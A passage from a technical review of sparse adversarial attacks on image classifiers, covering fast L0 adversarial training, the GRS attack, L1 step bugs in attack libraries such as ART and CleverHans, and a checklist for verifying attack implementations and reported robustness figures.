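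The robustness does not carry over well to other arrangements of pixels. The same model had only 26.7% robust accuracy when the attacker could change one 5 × 5 patch anywhere in the picture, even though the patch has just 25 pixels. Training on such patches raised robust accuracy to 55.9%.

Training is slow with twenty attack steps per batch, but when Zhong and colleagues reduced the attack to a single step, robust accuracy fell from 61.7% to 31.0% with TRADES and from 36.2% to 0.0% without it. They attributed the collapse to poorly chosen perturbation locations, and one of their tests supports this. They scaled down the single-step perturbations by various factors, which often reveals a collapsed model under L-infinity. Here, accuracy never fell below 69% at any scale, although sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to zero. Rescaling missed the weakness because the model was vulnerable at other pixels,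 and rescaling does not change which pixels are perturbed. The model classified images with the full single-step perturbation more accurately than the originals, at 90.4% against 77.5%.

Zhong and colleagues also found that the training loss is unusually rough under an L0 limit. A tiny change to the model's parameters can move the worst perturbation to entirely different pixels, which makes the training gradient jump. Their bound on the size of this jump grows with the distance between the old and new perturbations. Under a limit of 120 pixels, two valid perturbations can be up to about 27 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with about 7 for an L1 radius of 24, 3.5 for an L-infinity radius of 8/255, and 1 for an L2 radius of 0.5. In their measurements, the loss was more sharply curved under an L0 limit of one pixel than under any of these other limits.

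Their remedy smooths the loss in two ways. Soft labels replace the single correct class with a spread of probabilities, for example an average of the model's own past predictions. A trade-off loss mixes the loss on the original picture with the loss on the attacked one. The table shows robust accuracy after one-step training, at k = 20:

| One-step training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0% |
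| Trade-off loss | 2.6% |
| Soft labels from past predictions | 29.3% |
| TRADES, which includes both ideas | 31.0% |
| TRADES with soft labels from past predictions | 61.4% |
| The same with random noise added to the pictures | 63.0% |

Soft labels clearly contribute the most, since training with the trade-off loss alone still collapses. Training with the full combination takes 50 minutes. Adding the same techniques to 20-step training gives 65.5% but takes more than five hours. Smoothing also improves slow training, and it brings the fast version to within 2.5 points of the slow one.

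Smoothness also seems to explain why the original 20-step method stops attacking a training picture as soon as the model misclassifies it. Without this early stop, the plain version collapsed too, and its parameter gradients grew very large.

### Letting the loss decide

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) offers an explanation for why Sparse-RS can beat gradient attacks. Sparse-PGD moves to every new picture it computes, even when it is no better. This is reasonable for short steps, but changing a pixel completely is a long step. If λ bounds how fast the gradient changes within one colour pixel, the predicted effect of the change can be off by as much as 1.5λ. A shorter step length does not help because the pixel still has to move across its range.

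The paper measured this error during actual searches. On nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On the two models trained on Sparse-PGD, the correlation was negative, so the gradient's predictions were worse than random guessing.

Sparse-RS avoids such errors because it never accepts a worse picture. In a simplified case, 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels are helpful, their effects add up, and the attack needs ten of them among the 20 pixels it changes. An attack that swaps pixels at random and accepts every swap then succeeds about once in 70 million steps, but one that keeps only improvements needs about 300.

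The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), combines this rule with gradients. It scores each unchanged pixel by slope times room, the same quantity that very long PGD0 steps maximise. It then randomly draws pixels to add, mildly favouring high scores, and pixels to remove, more strongly favouring those that seem to contribute least. Each added pixel takes the extreme colour that the gradient's signs indicate. GRS keeps the swap only if the true margin between the correct class and the best wrong class shrinks, and it does not propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap.

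| Model | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity (Wang) | 8.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 (Sehwag) | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Sparse-PGD | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Sparse-PGD with TRADES | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity (XCiT), k = 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

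In 17 of 18 such settings, GRS was stronger than the ensemble or within one point of it, with less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation. The exception was the L2-trained model by Sehwag and colleagues. The acceptance rule had a much larger effect than any other component of GRS. When GRS accepted every swap, robust accuracy rose by 9 to 29 points.

Sparse attacks are also spreading beyond classification. *SegPAR* (2026) attacks segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, using only their predicted labels.

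GRS's result on the TRADES model remains unexplained. The measurements suggest that gradients should be misleading there, yet GRS beats Sparse-RS by 3.4 points and becomes weaker when its gradient-based choices are replaced with random ones.

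## Checking an implementation and a reported result

An attack with a wrong step or projection usually still runs and returns valid images, so the only symptom may be a robust accuracy that is too high. Such errors have gone unnoticed for a long time in public attack libraries, especially under L1.

### The L1 step in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

In 2024, GitHub user ego-thales reported in *L¹ FGM is wrong + extend to all p >= 1* that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source attack library, computed its L1 step by dividing the gradient by its L1 norm. This step has the correct L1 length of 1, but it is not the steepest step of that length. For the gradient (0.8, −0.5, 0.1, 0), ART's step is (0.571, −0.357, 0.071, 0), which increases the loss by about 0.64 to first order. The one-coordinate step (1, 0, 0, 0) increases it by 0.8.

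For a gradient g, the old step gains ‖g‖₂²/‖g‖₁, which is at most the largest absolute entry of g by Hölder's inequality. The bug report omits the square, but its conclusion is right. For 3,072 normally distributed gradient entries, the old step gains only about a third as much as the steepest step.

The correction came from eliegoudout, in *[FIX + Enhancement] FGM and PGD*. It implements the general steepest step for every p from 1 to infinity, including the one-coordinate step for p = 1. It also keeps an approximate projection as the default, under an option called "suboptimal". The toolbox already contained an exact projection, but the attack classes could not call it.

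ART's maintainers merged the correction and released it in version 1.18.0 in mid-2024, so the same call with the norm set to 1 runs a different attack in that version than in earlier ones. The release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *ART 1.18.0*, list the change both as support for all norms and as a fix to the scaling of gradients. The latest version listed in pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* is 1.20.1, from July 2025. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* mentions no change to the step or the projection, so current versions most likely still take the one-coordinate step.

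The new step is better for a single step on a linear loss, which is the problem it solves. It can be worse in a loop because it stalls when its coordinate reaches the end of the pixel range. No one seems to have compared the two versions on real networks.

The library's own tests did not catch the error in the old step. Some of them failed after the correction because they compared the attack's output with stored values from the old code. Such tests detect changes in behaviour but cannot show that the original behaviour was right.

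### The missing division in CleverHans

In *Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation*, the user iamgroot42 alleged that the L2 attack in CleverHans, another attack library, was missing a normalisation step. The user could not find any line that divided the gradient by its length, although Mądry's group does this in its own code.

Another user replied that normalisation is a heuristic and not strictly part of projected gradient descent. He added that under L2 one can undo its effect by changing the step size for each example, but this is true only if the step size also changes at every iteration. The discussion ended without a ruling from the maintainers.

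The CleverHans attack probably always divided by the gradient's length, in a function called by its single-step routine. The attack passes its step length to that routine as the radius. A PyTorch version of the routine, covered in IRT SystemX's *Coverage for robustAI/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/fast_gradient_method.py* (2025), imports a function called "optimize_linear", and maximising a linear function under an L2 limit requires dividing by the gradient's length. This case is therefore poor evidence that released software has omitted the division, but it shows how hard the question is to settle by reading code. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 and rerunning the attack would have settled it in minutes.

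Omitting gradient normalisation matters. In AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks*, normalising a single raw gradient step greatly raises the success rate.

### What the libraries compute for L1

An evaluator who asks for "L1 projected gradient descent" gets quite different things from different libraries.

| Library | Basic L1 attack loop | L1 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| ART before 1.18.0 | Gradient divided by its L1 norm | |
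| ART from 1.18.0 | One-coordinate step, approximate projection | |
| CleverHans | Raises an error | SLIDE |
| IRT SystemX | Raises an error | |
| SecML-Torch | One-coordinate step, shared between ties | |
| Foolbox | None in its documentation | EAD, Brendel and Bethge, FMN |
| Adversarial Library | None listed | FMN, PDPGD |

According to the error message in CleverHans, the L1 step changes only one pixel at a time, and users should turn to SLIDE. The message in IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent* is a request to test a strong L1 attack rigorously before anyone enables the option. An error is safer than a weak default here because it alerts the user to the problem.

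CleverHans clips the picture to the pixel range in its single-step routine, before the loop projects it onto the ball. The loop itself shows only the projection and a second clip, which just removes rounding errors. Under L2, this amounts to clipping first and then rescaling, the more accurate of the two shortcuts.

The one-coordinate step in SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.optimization.gradient_processing* may be flawed because the code finds the largest gradient magnitude in the whole batch, not in each image. In a batch of 100 images, only the image with the largest entry would change in a given iteration, unless there were ties. Cross-entropy tends to give the largest gradients to images that the model already misclassifies, so most steps could go to images on which the attack has already succeeded. This conclusion comes from reading the code, and nobody seems to have reported the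 behavior as a defect. Attacking one image at a time would avoid the problem. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* imports separate constraints for the L1 ball and the pixel range, which suggests that the library applies them one after the other.

Foolbox's documentation lists projected gradient descent only for L2 and L-infinity, but Cinà and colleagues benchmarked an L1 version from Foolbox, so the documentation does not cover every release. That version performed poorly. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists FMN and PDPGD under L1 for Adversarial Library, and both were among the strongest L1 attacks in the same benchmark.

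### Checks on the code

These checks need no trained network. They start with the smallest parts, so the first failure usually shows where the error is.

1. Run the projection alone on small cases. With changes of (0.6, 0.4, 0.1), an L1 radius of 0.5 and no pixel limit nearby, the exact answer is (0.35, 0.15, 0). An output of (0.27, 0.18, 0.05) means that the program rescales instead of thresholding. Then repeat the test near a pixel limit, with the three-coordinate example from the L1 projection section, where the exact answer is (0.1, 0.35, 0.05). Projecting any result a second time should change nothing.

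2. Run one step alone, without projection, and multiply it by the gradient. For the gradient (0.8, −0.5, 0.1, 0) and step length 1, the gain should be 1.4 under L-infinity, 0.949 under L2 and 0.8 for the one-coordinate L1 step. A top-k step with k = 2 should gain 0.65. The old ART step fails this test with 0.64.

3. Attack a linear model, for which one can compute the best perturbation exactly. The next part gives the expected results.

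4. Multiply the loss by 1,000 and run the attack again from the same starting point. Sign steps, normalised L2 steps and top-k steps should all return the same picture, apart from rounding. If the attack becomes stronger, either the program doesn't normalise the gradient or some gradients were so small that they had rounded to zero. The factor must multiply the loss, because multiplying the class scores changes the direction of the gradient as well as its length. Attacks that use raw gradients, such as RGD, fail this test by design.

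5. Attack the same picture alone and as part of a batch, with the same starting point and with the model in evaluation mode. The results should agree. A disagreement suggests that the program computes a norm or a maximum over the whole batch.

6. Change each option and confirm that the output changes. In April 2024, eliegoudout (2024), in *Attack > Evasion > Momentum Iterative Method*, reported that ART's momentum attack did not always carry its momentum from one iteration to the next. He believed that it was in effect only the basic iterative attack, and suggested adding a test with a different decay value.

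### The linear model in detail

One test runs the attack on a mid-grey picture with 3,072 coordinates and a two-class linear model whose weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss points in the same direction everywhere for this model, so the test can use the attack's real code and loss. The weights may need scaling down so that the model's probabilities don't round to 0 or 1. The gains below are changes in the model's score before any scaling.

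Under L-infinity at radius 8/255, the attack should move every coordinate by the full radius, for a gain of about 77. Under L2 at radius 0.5, the perturbation should be a multiple of the weights, for a gain of about 28. Both attacks should match the exact solution to within rounding error if the number of steps times the step length is at least the radius.

L1 is the most informative case. The exact solution at radius 12 moves the 24 coordinates with the largest weights to their limits. The table shows where several versions of the attack settle.

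| L1 attack | Gain | Share of the best gain | Share of the radius used | Coordinates changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 35.6 | 100% | 100% | 24 |
| 31 equal changes, exact projection | 34.6 | 97% | 100% | 31 |
| Gradient divided by its L1 norm, rescaled to the radius | 15.0 | 42% | 100% | 3,072 |
| One coordinate, blocked coordinates not excluded | 1.9 | 5% | 4% | 1 |

The second row's result is expected, because a step of 31 equal changes keeps the 31 coordinates equal after projection, so the attack cannot concentrate on the best 24. The third row is the old ART step with the simplest approximate projection. It uses the whole radius but puts most of it on coordinates with small weights, so a check of the norm alone would miss the problem. In the last row, the one-coordinate loop repeats a step that the pixel range cancels. On a real network the slopes change as the picture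 moves, so the attack may stop repeating that step and the gap should be smaller.

Testing on a mid-grey picture does not detect project-then-clip, because the 31 changes settle at 0.39 each, below the limit of 0.5, so clipping never changes the picture. The test should therefore also include random pictures and pictures with many coordinates at 0 or 1.

### Checks on a finished attack

The remaining checks use the real classifier and the attacked pictures.

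7. Confirm that both constraints hold. Compute the norm of each perturbation and the smallest and largest coordinate outside the attack program, in double precision. A common error is to apply the radius after standardising the picture, which means subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, an L1 radius of 12 in standardised units is only 3 in ordinary pixel units.

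8. Compute the share of the radius used, but only for pictures that still have the correct class, because many attacks stop once they succeed. L-infinity and L2 attacks should normally use nearly all of it. So should an L1 attack with the exact projection, once it has changed enough coordinates. Project-then-clip with steps of 3.06 can leave up to a quarter of an L1 radius of 12 unused. A share near zero points to a stalled one-coordinate attack or an L2 attack without normalisation.

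9. Count the changed coordinates, ignoring changes below half a brightness level. Under L-infinity, most coordinates should be at one of their limits. Under L1 at radius 12, a count of one or two suggests stalling, and a count in the thousands suggests a step or projection that spreads the radius too thinly. Successful L1 attacks on CIFAR-10 usually fall well between these extremes.

10. Plot the loss and the robust accuracy against the number of iterations. The highest loss so far should rise quickly and then flatten. If doubling the iterations still lowers robust accuracy noticeably, the reported figure is too high. A flat curve from the beginning suggests a blocked step or a zero gradient. ART can record the gradient norms and the total loss for each batch, according to the release notes collected by Safety CLI. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox shows that this logging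 is off by default.

11. Increase the radius until the attack must succeed. At an L-infinity radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey picture a single class, so the true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most about 10%. An L2 radius of 27.7 or an L1 radius of 1,536 has the same effect. A much higher measured figure means that the attack has failed. NewReleases' *ART 1.5.0* describes a tool that draws accuracy against radius with projected gradient descent and looks for signs of gradient masking.

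12. Run an attack that uses no gradients. It should normally be weaker than a good gradient attack with a similar amount of computation. If it is much stronger, the gradients are misleading.

### When the gradient is zero

A correct implementation can pass the first six checks and still badly overestimate robustness. For example, the MNIST classifier that Tramèr and Boneh trained on L-infinity attacks in 2019 had 66.9% accuracy against SLIDE under an L1 limit of 10, but only 15.0% against the Pointwise attack, which uses no gradients. Pointwise starts from an image that the model misclassifies and moves each coordinate as far back towards the original as it can without restoring the correct class.

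The cause is the thresholding first layer mentioned earlier, whose filters have the form

z = max(0, a(x − 0.3)), with a > 0.

Here x is the brightness of a pixel, and 0.3 is the L-infinity radius used in training. Most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are black (x = 0). An L-infinity attack within that radius can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3, where z is still zero. The filter therefore removes the whole perturbation at black pixels, and the robustness this provides under that limit is real.

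If an L1 attack spreads its radius of 10 equally over N black pixels, with N between 10 and 33, the total brightness above the threshold is 10 − 0.3N. This total is largest when the attack turns ten pixels completely white. But the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so it does not indicate that this change would help.

No step rule can recover this information. The sign of zero is zero, and normalising a gradient cannot change its zero entries. A top-k step changes only pixels that are already bright enough to have a nonzero gradient, and multiplying the loss by 1,000 leaves the zero entries at zero. A random start does not help much either, because an L1 perturbation of 10 spread evenly over MNIST's 784 pixels changes each by about 0.013, far below the threshold.

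In an ordinary image classifier, usually only a small share of coordinates have a gradient of exactly zero, so a large share is an easily checked warning sign. An attacker who finds the cause can still use gradients, for example by replacing a threshold with a smooth function when computing them.

The models that Tramèr and Boneh trained on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together also learned thresholds. They appeared to resist L1 and L2 attacks because the training attacks followed the same useless gradients. Models trained on L1 or L2 attacks alone seemed to be genuinely robust to those attacks, although the training objective can favour gradient masking.

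A gradient-free attack can also miss adversarial examples, so evaluators should combine it with gradient attacks image by image, as L1-AutoAttack does.

### What a paper should report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the attack and to judge whether it worked. "L1 projected gradient descent at radius 12" is too little, because that description fits most rows of the linear-model table. A paper should give:

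- the norm, the radius and the pixel scale, and for L0 whether the limit counts pixels or coordinates;
- the step rule, the step length, the number of coordinates per L1 step and the treatment of blocked coordinates;
- the projection, stating whether it is exact for the ball and the pixel range together;
- the loss, the number of iterations and restarts, and the starting point;
- the library and its version number, with any changed defaults;
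- robust accuracy for each attack separately and for all of them combined, including at least one gradient-free attack;
- robust accuracy at several radii, and at the main radius with at least twice as many iterations;
- the median share of the radius used and the median number of changed coordinates, for the images that survived.

A report should give the number of test images with every accuracy figure. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point difference between models tested on separate samples could easily be due to chance. An evaluator can compare two attacks more precisely by running both on the same model and images and counting the images on which only one succeeds.

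Authors should also release the attacked images at full precision, because rounding to 256 levels can erase small L1 changes. Anyone can then check both constraints and the predicted classes without running the attack. For images where the attack failed, they can also measure how much of the radius it used and how many coordinates it changed.
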